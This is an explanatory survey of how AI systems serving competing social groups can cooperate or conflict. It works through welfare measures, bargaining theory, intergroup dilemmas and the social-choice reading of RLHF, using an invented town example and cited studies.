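# AI systems that serve competing social groups: cooperation, conflict and fair aggregation

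## Groups, their AI systems and the settings they share

Social groups with opposed interests increasingly interact through AI systems. Most research on AI alignment, which aims to make a system act on the goals of the person it serves, has dealt with one system and one person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this "single-single" alignment and argues that it is insufficient because people's goals differ and often conflict. A system can serve its user well while users as a whole end up worse off than necessary, or while one group of them ends up with nothing. Research on AI and groups therefore studies group-level outcomes, meaning how a shared setting affects each group and the relations between groups. It takes most of its tools from game theory, which analyses the choices of parties whose results depend on one another, and social choice, the mathematical study of procedures that turn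 many people's preferences into one decision.

### Shared models, delegates and mediators

A shared model is one AI system that behaves the same way for all groups. In local government, for example, city employees in Washington State have tried ChatGPT for answering residents' emails, writing speeches and drafting policy, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Residents with different views may then receive replies from the same system, and they disagree about whether that is acceptable. When 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County met in spring 2026 to advise the county on AI, some wanted the county to use no AI, while others feared that it would fall behind without the technology. The county cannot give each camp its own policy, so somebody has to combine the residents' preferences, as the group tried to do in 35 recommendations. Companies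 that train chatbots face the same task on a larger scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers, becomes a way of combining preferences when those people disagree.

A delegate is an AI agent that negotiates, votes or deliberates for one person or group. Both sides in American health insurance disputes already use an early form of this. Insurers use AI to process claims, and Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, reports that several businesses and nonprofits have launched tools for patients. Software companies typically charge $40 or $50 for a tool that turns a patient's documents into an appeal letter. Rogin, Mufson and Immell (2025), in *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, interviewed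 the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who called the situation an "AI arms race". She said that very few patients appeal, although most who do succeed. She expects insurers to answer better appeals with better software, and patients and their doctors do not have the same resources.

In the insurance case, the patient still submits the letter. With fuller delegation, the agent acts while the person is away, as AI delegates did in the Project Deal experiment. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on agents that deliberate for absent citizens, lists the requirements for such delegation: the person writes their own input, the agent acts on it in their absence, and the person can inspect and correct what the agent said in their name.

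A mediator helps parties find a common position without representing any of them. Online dispute resolution is an everyday example. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes the technology as a "fourth party" that works beside the human mediator. The AI analyses how similar disputes ended, drafts documents and generates joint agreements. Political mediators such as the Habermas Machine have a looser aim, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes as a shared understanding that can come before negotiation or decision.

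The choice of arrangement changes where the groups' disagreement has to be handled, but doesn't remove it. When each group has its own delegate, the disagreement is handled in negotiation, where each agent may serve its side faithfully and the sides may still fail to reach a deal. When the groups share a model, the disagreement has to be handled in the system's design. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that when one agent acts for many people, the problem of getting agents to cooperate becomes the problem of respecting everyone's preferences at once. The arrangements can also overlap. Delegates on opposite sides may run on the same chatbot, so one company's design decisions affect both sides of the negotiation.

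### A town with one assistant

An invented example introduces the terms used to describe combining preferences. A town of 60 northerners and 40 southerners shares one AI assistant, which can follow policy A, B or C. The policies might be three ways of answering questions about a disputed road. Each northerner values A at 10, B at 7 and C at 2, while each southerner values them at 0, 6 and 10. If the town reaches no agreement, it has no assistant and everyone gets 0.

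The town's preference profile is the full list of these values for every resident. An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes a preference profile and returns one decision. Majority vote is one such rule. Here it returns A, which all 60 northerners put first and which beats both B and C by 60 to 40 in head-to-head votes. The vote counts which policy each resident prefers but not by how much, so it leaves out that a move from A to B would lower each northerner's value by 3 and raise each southerner's by 6.

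Welfare measures use the values themselves to assign a number to every policy, and each measure's aggregation rule chooses the policy with the highest number. Total welfare, or utilitarian welfare, is the sum of everyone's values. Worst-off welfare, or egalitarian welfare, is the lowest value anyone gets. Nash welfare is the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

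| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of 60 northerners | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Value to each of 40 southerners | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| First-choice votes | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Total welfare | 600 | 660 | 520 |
| Value to a member of the worst-off group | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Nash welfare, each group as one party | 0 | 42 | 20 |

B wins on all three measures but gets no first-choice votes. The Nash figures treat each group as a single party, so 42 is 7 times 6. Multiplying the gains of all 100 residents instead gives the larger group more weight, and B still comes first.

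The three measures agree here because of the particular numbers chosen. If each northerner valued A at 12 instead of 10 and the southerners still valued it at zero, A's total would rise to 720 and exceed B's, but B would still be better on the other two measures. This is because a sum does not depend on how value is distributed among people. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with two chatbot responses, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first.

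Measures that give extra weight to the badly off also have a drawback, because a single person can change the result. If one southerner came to value B at zero, B's total would fall only from 660 to 654. But the lowest value that any one resident places on B would fall to zero, and so would the product of all residents' values. Both measures would then rank C first, even though the other 99 people's values had not changed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a study of how to distribute help while protecting personal data, keeps to the sum largely for this reason.

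Comparing total welfare also requires a common unit, and nobody has a scale on which a southerner's 6 and a northerner's 7 are comparable. If the southerners had reported the same preferences in numbers twice as large, C would have the highest total welfare, with 920 to B's 900. Nash welfare would double for every policy, leaving their order unchanged. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows the same contrast in games, where a standard measure of lost efficiency changes with one player's units if welfare is a sum but not if it is a product. Worst-off welfare needs comparable units too, since dividing the southerners' values by ten would make C the best policy by that measure. Nash welfare does not need them, but it requires a definite zero point, and groups may well dispute what each would have without an agreement.

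These measures are all cases of the power mean, which *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses. It raises each person's value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies by total welfare. As p approaches zero, it ranks them by the product of all residents' values, and as p goes to negative infinity, it approaches the value of the worst-off person. Policy C scores 5.2, about 3.8 and 2 at these three settings, so a lower p penalises C more for its effect on the northerners. Policy B's score falls only from 6.6 to 6. Choosing p means deciding how much inequality to accept, which is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

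A designer can also keep the sum as the objective but set a minimum, or floor, for each group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) takes this approach to deciding whose preferences a system should spend a limited budget on learning. Its objective is high welfare, subject to a minimum average for every subgroup. In the town, a floor of 5 for both groups rules out A and C. A floor of 7 for both rules out every option, so somebody would have to decide whose floor to lower.

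### What a group-level outcome consists of

The table shows both total welfare and the gap between groups. The gap between a northerner and a southerner is 10 points under A, 1 under B and 8 under C. When each side has its own delegate, a gap may also arise because one delegate is better than the other. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) proposes ways to track this, including comparing the test scores of free and paid agents and matching stronger agents against weaker ones in controlled strategic games.

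Minority influence is harder to see because it depends on what would have happened if the minority's preferences had been different. Under majority vote, the southerners in this town can vote but have no influence, because the 60 northerners are a majority on their own and A wins whatever the southerners prefer. Under a rule that maximises total welfare, the southerners' values do matter. The rule chooses B, but it would choose A if the southerners cared nothing for any of the policies. A minority can also fare well under a decision it did not influence.

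Hostility concerns how groups treat one another, apart from their stakes in the decision. Two groups may both accept B and still dislike each other. One sign of hostility is in-group favouritism, which means giving more to members of one's own group than to outsiders. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether a group boundary alone is enough to produce such favouritism in AI agents, and whether the favouritism changes when the agents believe they are dealing with humans. Nothing in the town's profile would predict the results.

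The remaining component is whether cooperation lasts. Researchers can learn little about this from a single decision, so they repeat the interaction and watch for breakdown. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), for example, measures how long simulated populations survive. Durability also matters when assessing the other components, because a high total in the first year is worth little if one group then withdraws.

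### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in settings with several AI agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether cooperation is desirable. Agents fail to cooperate in both miscoordination, where they have the same goal, and conflict, where their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation in a setting that ought to be competitive, such as a market.

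The report demonstrates miscoordination with two language models that gave driving instructions as an ambulance approached from behind. The researchers had trained one model on the American rule of yielding to the right and the other on an Indian rule of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Social groups that share an aim but follow different conventions could have a similar problem. Groups with opposed interests fall outside the definition of miscoordination, which requires identical preferences over outcomes. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems communicate better, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

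Conflict is the failure most relevant to such groups. The report defines it broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly overlap and partly clash. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier, or Pareto optimal, if nobody can gain without somebody else losing; *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) states this condition formally, next to the three welfare measures. War, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishery all count as conflict under this definition. In the town, failure to agree is conflict because everyone gets zero and B would be better for all. A less obvious case is when control of the assistant changes hands, with A in force half the time and C the other half. Northerners would then average 6 and southerners 5, while B gives them 7 and 6.

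Policy A under majority rule, however, is not conflict in this sense. It lies on the Pareto frontier, even though the southerners get nothing, because any move away from it would make the northerners worse off. The definition covers only waste, not how benefits are divided, and the report treats fairness separately, as a question of ethics. If freedom from conflict were the only test, a setting in which one group takes everything could pass.

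Collusion has no universally accepted definition, but the term usually refers to secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. The report's example is German petrol retailing, where researchers found that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins, at drivers' expense, by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one. Among social groups, the danger is that delegates for two groups agree easily and a third group, with no delegate present, is left worse off.

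### What each kind of evidence can show

The results for the town are certain because they are arithmetic. Theory of this kind shows what follows from a profile and a rule when the assumptions hold, but it cannot show that a real population has such a profile or that people would report it honestly.

Audits examine how an actual system behaves. A team at the University of Chicago has built CivicChats, a chatbot that discusses ballot measures with voters on all sides, and a set of rubrics that check whether its conversations are even-handed and whether it tends to flatter. A good score would show how the chatbot behaves in the conversations reviewed, but not whether voters benefit from using it. The team is studying that question, according to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*

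Simulated societies, in which many AI agents interact over time, let researchers observe favouritism or collapse at modest cost and without harming anyone. But the results may depend on how the simulated world is designed. In the study of survival times, altruistic populations did best in a harsh environment, while mixed populations did better in a rich one. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for research on how well such simulations match real deployments, which more simulation cannot establish.

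Experiments with people measure real reactions instead of simulated ones. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares human and AI mediators by the points each side obtains in disputes between buyers and sellers. Where the two sides had much to gain from trading concessions, sellers scored higher with the AI mediator. Such a comparison can show whether the kind of mediator affects the bargain. But points are a stand-in for real stakes, and one dispute between two individuals is weak evidence of how two communities will get on a year later.

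Systems in public use have real consequences, but studies of them usually lack a comparison group, and their operators often disclose little. The insurance dispute has both problems. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84 per cent used AI and 68 per cent used it, or were exploring its use, to approve requests for treatment in advance. Only nine insurers said they used it or were considering it for denials. The federal agency that runs Medicare does not require insurers to explain how they reach these decisions, so the evidence comes mostly from patients, doctors and the insurers' own answers. Rogin and colleagues report that denials have risen as insurers have come to rely more on AI. AI may have caused the rise, or insurers may have tightened their criteria for other reasons and used AI to apply them.

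## Bargaining theory: why groups fight when a deal would suit both

A patient and an insurer who fight over a claim through several appeals both lose time and money. They would have saved most of it by agreeing at the start to the terms they reach in the end. Strikes, lawsuits and wars raise the same question of why the two sides did not settle earlier. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because both sides lose something by fighting, an explanation must show what kept them from a deal that both would have preferred. Showing that each side expected to gain from fighting is not enough. He wrote about states, but noted that research on why people go to court instead of settling follows the same logic.

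### The range of deals that beat fighting

Suppose two groups dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each uses up resources worth 10 whether it wins or loses. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each group, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than 40.

More generally, let p be group A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the two groups' costs of fighting as shares of the prize. A prefers a deal to fighting if A's share is above p − a, and B prefers a deal if A's share is below p + b. The bargaining range between these limits has width a + b. A stronger group can demand more, but its strength doesn't close the range. If A's chance rises to 80 per cent, the range shifts to between 70 and 90 per cent for A, but its width stays the same.

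The result assumes that the groups do not enjoy gambling for high stakes, that they can divide the prize and that there is one true probability of victory. Under these assumptions, Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational opponents might still fight: they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit to keeping a deal. He considered a third reason, indivisible stakes, logically possible but weaker. A university lecture, *The Causes of War*, adds the costs of peace as another reason. If guarding against each other took 15 from each group, an even split would be worth only 35 to each, and both might prefer a fight worth 40.

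Fearon deliberately left out irrational leaders and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer its harms, although he thought the second kind very important in practice. The omission matters for social groups because their spokespeople may benefit from a quarrel that harms their members. An AI delegate instructed by such a spokesperson could bargain perfectly and still pass up deals that the members would want.

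### Private information

Now suppose each group puts its own chance of winning at 65 per cent. Each values fighting at 65 − 10 = 55 and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 110, so no split of 100 satisfies both. With these costs, the range disappears once the two estimates total more than 120 per cent.

Fearon did not think such optimism fully explained war. The two estimates cannot both be right, and a rational group that meets a confident rival should wonder what the rival knows. If the groups pooled their information, their estimates would converge and there would again be deals that both prefer to fighting. They may refuse because each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, or because revealing an advantage would destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's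 chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan of attack. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and revealing the plan would have helped Russia counter it.

A fight can also break out when the groups agree about the odds but A does not know how costly B finds fighting. Suppose the cost to B is either 10 or 30. B will accept a demand of 60 either way, but will accept a demand of 80 only if its cost is 30. A fight is worth 40 to A on average. If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B's cost is 10, demanding 80 gives A an average of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. This is more than the certain 60, so A rationally accepts a 25 per cent risk of a fight.

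Asking B how much a war would hurt it would not help, because B would claim to be tough whether or not it was. In Fearon's model, an announcement that B can make at no loss to itself changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. Mobilising troops is more informative because a bluffer would hesitate to do it, but such signals can also make war more likely.

AI delegates could help if both groups let a neutral program read their confidential files and publish only a proposed split. Japan could then have proved its strength without revealing its plan. However, the program would need a way to check the files, since a group that gains by bluffing its rival has the same incentive to bluff the program. Without such checks, delegates could make matters worse. They can produce unlimited threats and assurances with almost no effort, and a rational opponent ignores messages that are so easy to produce.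 A delegate that sees only its own side's reports may also make its group's optimism seem more precise than it is.

### Commitment problems

Two groups may agree about the odds and the costs and still be unable to trust each other. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is worth 65 − 10 = 55, so each group needs at least 55 to leave the other alone, and again no split of 100 gives both that much. The numbers are the same as in the case of mutual optimism, but here sharing information would not help. If the first attacker won only 55 per cent of the time, both groups would still accept any split between 45–55 and 55–45. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every deal. He thought it more likely to narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

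A shift in power creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the groups contest 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a fight this year takes both. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B. If B waits, A can offer it at most 100 this year. Next year a fight would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A could take everything. Both groups would do better than fighting if B got 140 over the two years and A got 60, since A expects only 50 from a fight. But B would receive the last 40 next year, when A would have no reason to hand it over. Fearon argued that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

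Software could make A's promise binding. A might deposit next year's 40 with a program that both sides can inspect and neither can change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI systems could also monitor agreements, which would make surprise attacks harder to prepare. But a delegate's promise is less firm if its owner can replace or reprogram it. The same ability to make binding commitments also lets a delegate make binding threats. If each group's delegate irrevocably demands 60 of the 100, the groups will fight even though both know an even split would be better. That report lists extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks.

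Fast monitoring exposes a broken promise sooner, but fast action can increase the reward for striking first and leave people less time to intervene. A sudden improvement in one group's delegate could also shift the balance of power. Experiments have measured how much gaps between delegates matter. Fearon pointed out that a rising side may avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. A group with a better AI system might likewise share it or agree to cap its use.

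### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes, such as a single office or a holy site, seem impossible to split. If one group gets a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing, the loser would rather fight for an expected payoff of 40. Fearon argued that most disputes involve several issues, so the winner can compensate the loser with money or concessions on another issue. The groups can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

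A fair coin toss is worth 50 to each group beforehand, more than the 40 each expects from fighting. But after the toss, the loser has nothing and still expects 40 from a fight. Indivisibility is therefore another commitment problem, because the toss settles the dispute only if something binds the loser to accept the result.

Delegates could search many issues at once for acceptable trades and run a draw that both sides can verify, but they could not easily overcome a group's refusal to treat the prize as tradable. Before the Franco-Prussian war, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have alternated as king, but this would have broken too many conventions to be workable. A delegate told to win the site and not authorized to accept anything else would make a divisible dispute indivisible.

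### Cooperation inside groups that feeds conflict between them

Fearon's model treats each side as a single actor. But members of a group share the benefits of a victory whether or not they helped to win it, so each would rather leave the effort to others. Bornstein's *The Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma Game as a Model of Intergroup Conflict* proposes a game that combines this conflict within groups with the conflict between them.

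In this example, two groups of two people compete, and each person can contribute to their group's struggle or hold back. A contributor gives up 3, adds 2 to each member of their own group, including themselves, and takes 2 from each rival. The contributor gets back only 2 of the 3 and so loses 1. Their group gains 1 overall, because its two members receive 4 for the 3 given up, while the rival group loses 4. The table shows the result for each member when both people in a group make the same choice.

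| | Rivals hold back | Rivals contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Own group holds back | 0 | −4 |
| Own group contributes | 1 | −3 |

If all four people follow their own interest, nobody contributes, there is no conflict, and everyone stays at 0. If one group then gets a delegate that enforces contributions, perhaps by collecting them automatically, each of its members is better off by 1 whatever the rivals do. The rivals have the same reason to adopt such a delegate. When both groups have one, each delegate has solved its own group's problem of getting members to contribute, but all four people end at −3, worse off than with no delegates.

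People's behaviour in experiments partly fits this argument. *Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reviews two experiments that compared the intergroup game with an equivalent dilemma inside a single group. Participants were initially more willing to contribute when there was a rival group, although their own incentives were the same. In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (2000), Goren and Bornstein had 120 students play 60 rounds in teams of three and let teammates talk to each other in half of the 20 sessions. Players contributed 63 per cent of the time with discussion and 25 per cent without it.

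The average leaves out large differences between the ten sessions with discussion, and these complicate the argument. In four, both teams eventually stopped contributing and shared the best joint outcome. Three moved towards full conflict, and three stayed in between. Coordination within a team thus made the worst outcome possible, but it also let some teams make peace deliberately. Nobody in the peaceful sessions voiced mistrust of their own teammates, and Goren and Bornstein concluded that a group must be cohesive before it can cooperate effectively with another. A delegate that can enforce contributions can also enforce a truce, if its group wants one. Ten sessions with students who earned about $9 each are too few to show how often real groups would choose a truce.

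The argument also depends on contributions harming the rival group. If the same contribution gave each member of the giver's group 2 but took nothing from the rivals, full participation would leave everyone at 1. Enforcement is therefore more worrying when a group funds a campaign against its neighbours than when it funds its own school.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Delegates that want a deal, know all the facts and keep their promises can still fail to agree if they apply different standards of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

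In the town with one assistant, the northerners and southerners also share a hall, which is free for 90 hours a month. Each group gets 1 point for every hour it uses. The northerners could use all 90 hours, but the southerners have only enough activities for 45. Without an agreement, the hall stays shut and both get 0.

The Nash bargaining solution chooses the deal with the highest Nash welfare, the product of the two groups' gains. Here that deal gives each group 45 hours, for a product of 2,025. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each group the same fraction of the most it could get. The northerners could get at most 90 hours and the southerners 45, so they receive 60 and 30 hours respectively, two-thirds of the maximum in each case.

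Both solutions are efficient and impartial, and neither depends on the units in which a group measures its gains. They differ over whether unused possibilities should affect the split. If the southerners could use all 90 hours, both solutions would give each group 45. If the southerners can use at most 45, the Nash solution still gives them 45, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 30. The southerners can call this reduction arbitrary, since they were not going to get more than 45 anyway. The northerners can answer that under Nash the southerners get everything they could want, while the northerners get only half. Stastny and colleagues credit the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with ensuring that nobody loses when possibilities improve, but this holds only in a restricted form. Here the northerners drop from 60 hours to 45 when the southerners become able to use all 90.

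If the northerners' delegate insists on 60 hours and the southerners' delegate insists on 45, the demands total 105 hours and the hall stays shut. Either delegate's proposal would have been better for both groups than a closed hall.

Stastny and colleagues produced failures of this kind with simple learning agents. In one game, two agents received nothing unless they chose the same option. One option gave them rewards of 4 and 1, which is the higher total, and the other gave them 2 each, which is more equal. Separately trained agents with the same standard for judging outcomes did slightly worse than agents trained together, but those with different standards did much worse. In a more complex game, some agents wrongly treated a rival's attempt to even out the rewards as cheating and punished it.

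One reply is that delegates can be flexible. The researchers built agents that accept several standards and switch when they recognise that the other side is using a different one. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no standard in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If the northerners' delegate accepts either solution and the southerners' accepts only the Nash solution, the southerners always get their 45 hours. Each group then has a reason to send a stubborn delegate, and two stubborn delegates with different standards get nothing.

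Groups may often favour whichever standard gives them more, which would make this ordinary bargaining. But if they agree that the standard must be impartial, they have less to dispute. Under any impartial standard, for example, payoffs of 15 and 10 are better than payoffs of 1 and 11. The experiments also differed from real negotiations because the agents knew each other's rewards, which real groups often conceal, and could not discuss which standard to use. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate about that question, and delegates built on language models can at least discuss it.

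### Retaliation and misread moves

Groups that expect to meet again can sometimes keep the peace without an outside enforcer. Suppose that each group in the contribution game plays tit-for-tat, copying what the other did in the previous round. A group that attacks by having both members contribute gains 1 per member now. If there is another round, the rivals retaliate and it loses 4 per member. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one in four. In other games, the threshold depends on how the immediate gain compares with the later loss.

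The threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that leaves nobody to retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Even if they would otherwise have met many more times, the victim cannot retaliate. Groups that can permanently exclude each other from a decision may be in a similar position.

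Deterrence also requires each group to correctly see what the other did. If two groups are at peace under tit-for-tat and one mistakes a harmless move for an attack, it retaliates, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns attacking. Each member then alternates between gaining 1 and losing 4, for an average loss of 1.5 per round. A second mistake can end the cycle, but it can also lock both groups into attacking every round, in which case each member loses 3 per round.

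A group can stop such a spiral by letting some attacks pass. In a long relationship, attacking the group remains unprofitable as long as it answers more than one attack in four, so it can forgive most of them. Teams in the experiment by Goren and Bornstein were much less forgiving. In the peaceful sessions, players contributed 4 per cent of the time after a round in which no rival contributed, but 86 per cent of the time after a round in which at least one did.

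The same experiment shows how easily a team can misread a peace offer. Cutting contributors from three to none in a single round was an effective signal, but rivals mostly did not respond to smaller cuts. The researchers suggest that a small cut looks like one member shirking, which invites rivals to press their advantage. A delegate could make its intent clearer by announcing a truce and letting the other side verify that every member is observing it. But when delegates respond to each other within seconds, one misreading can lead to many rounds of retaliation before anyone notices.

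Repeated dealings can also give a group a reason to fight. Fearon notes that a small group may enter a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Insurers and patients could face a milder version. An insurer that quickly concedes one appeal may encourage thousands more, so it can have reason to resist a claim that would be cheaper to pay than to fight.

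## Social-choice theory: combining the preferences of unequal groups in one model

When groups share one AI model, its developer combines their preferences during training, knowingly or not. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, the starting point of modern social choice theory, shows that there are limits to what any method of combining preferences can achieve.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group. Rankings may contain ties but not circles. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, two or more, no rule meets all of these conditions:

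- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, whatever they think of other options.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting on each pair of options does not always produce a ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a group in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. A rule called Ranked Pairs resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. If that is the majority for A over B, the ranking is B, then C, then A. The group then ranks B above A only because C is an option, even though most members prefer A to B.

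The theorem concerns guarantees for every possible electorate, and many actual votes cause no trouble. With two options, a majority vote meets all the conditions. Majority preferences also never form a cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This is true of the town with one assistant, where B lies between A and C for both groups and the majority ranking is A, B, C. Choosing only a winner instead of a full ranking does not avoid the problem in general, because a similar theorem applies.

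Rankings do not show how strongly anyone feels. If the values in the town's profile are comparable between people, a designer can rank the policies by total welfare and meet all four conditions, with the third now referring to residents' values for X and Y. But the values need a common unit or, as with Nash welfare, a fixed zero point. If each person's scale can be stretched and shifted independently, the impossibility returns, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. For a shared model, much therefore depends on whether the training data contain information about strength of preference.

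### RLHF as a vote

RLHF begins with comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the developer collects many such choices from many people. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score called its reward. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

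If two answers have equal rewards r, each has an even chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. The developer fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(k × reward), where a larger k means a weaker penalty.

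The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single set of rewards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person with those rewards a "mythical user". If the town's residents always pick the policy they value more and compare each pair equally often, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, each by 60 per cent to 40. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. A resident with these rewards would mildly prefer A, but the real residents hold strong and opposite views.

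The last step can turn this mild preference into almost exclusive use of policy A. If the original model followed each policy a third of the time, A's share rises to 43 per cent at k = 1 and 93 per cent at k = 10. Southerners then get an average value of 0.4. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify small aggregation errors in this way.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the annotator's social group. It proves that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly and a separate reward for each answer.

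In an election with three options, a Borda voter gives two points to their first choice, one to the second and none to the last. The 60 northerners give A two points each and B one, while the 40 southerners give C two and B one. A gets 120 points, B 100 and C 80, so the model follows A although B has the higher total welfare. Some developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces another voting rule, Copeland, which counts the majority contests that each option wins. A still comes first in the town, but the data no longer include the choices of the 40 per cent who disagreed.

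Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises school students on university admission. Most users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford to study.

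A Borda count replaces the value a person places on an answer with the answer's rank in that person's list. A desperate need can therefore count for no more than a mild wish. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be useful, because following the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also found conditions under which Borda and average utility give the same order. One is that people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every answer. This is plausible for careless mistakes but not for a dispute like the town's, where the groups are 10 points apart on A and only 1 apart on B.

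Borda also violates Arrow's third condition. Suppose the town adds policy D, a clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below B. Voters now give three, two, one and no points. B then wins by 200 points to A's 180, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. In RLHF, a language model usually writes the answers that annotators compare, and it may produce many variants of one answer and few of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It requires a measure of similarity, so the choice of measure can affect which group prevails.

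### Rewards that contradict everyone

In the Borda result, each answer has its own reward. A working reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features that answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and each annotator also ranks answers by such a sum. The paper tests training methods against axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable aggregation rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires y to receive a higher reward than z whenever every annotator prefers y to z. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a consistent ranking.

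Standard training can violate both. The failure of Pareto optimality is stranger, because any one annotator's own weights would order the unanimous pair correctly. But training has to find one set of weights for all the comparisons, and it can reduce total error more by fitting those that are frequent or involve large differences in features. If the features of the unanimous pair barely differ, the pair has little influence on the weights, and the model can rank it the opposite way from what both groups prefer. The proof covers a broad class of training objectives and, according to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended it to more complex reward models. It shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

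According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues fixed the problem by adapting a voting rule to weighted-sum rewards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead adds the axioms to the calculation as constraints. One version guarantees both axioms and two more: Condorcet consistency, which ranks an option first if it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and majority consistency, which ranks an option first if more than half the voters do.

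These repairs prevent absurd results but do not protect minorities. In the town, three of the four axioms require the model to put A first. The fourth, Pareto optimality, makes no difference because the groups disagree about every pair. A developer could therefore satisfy all four axioms and still leave the southerners with nothing.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Distortion measures how much is lost when a method lacks information about how strongly people hold their preferences. Gölz and colleagues define it as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. In the town, B's total utility of 660 is 1.1 times A's 600, so any method that chooses A has a distortion of at least 1.1.

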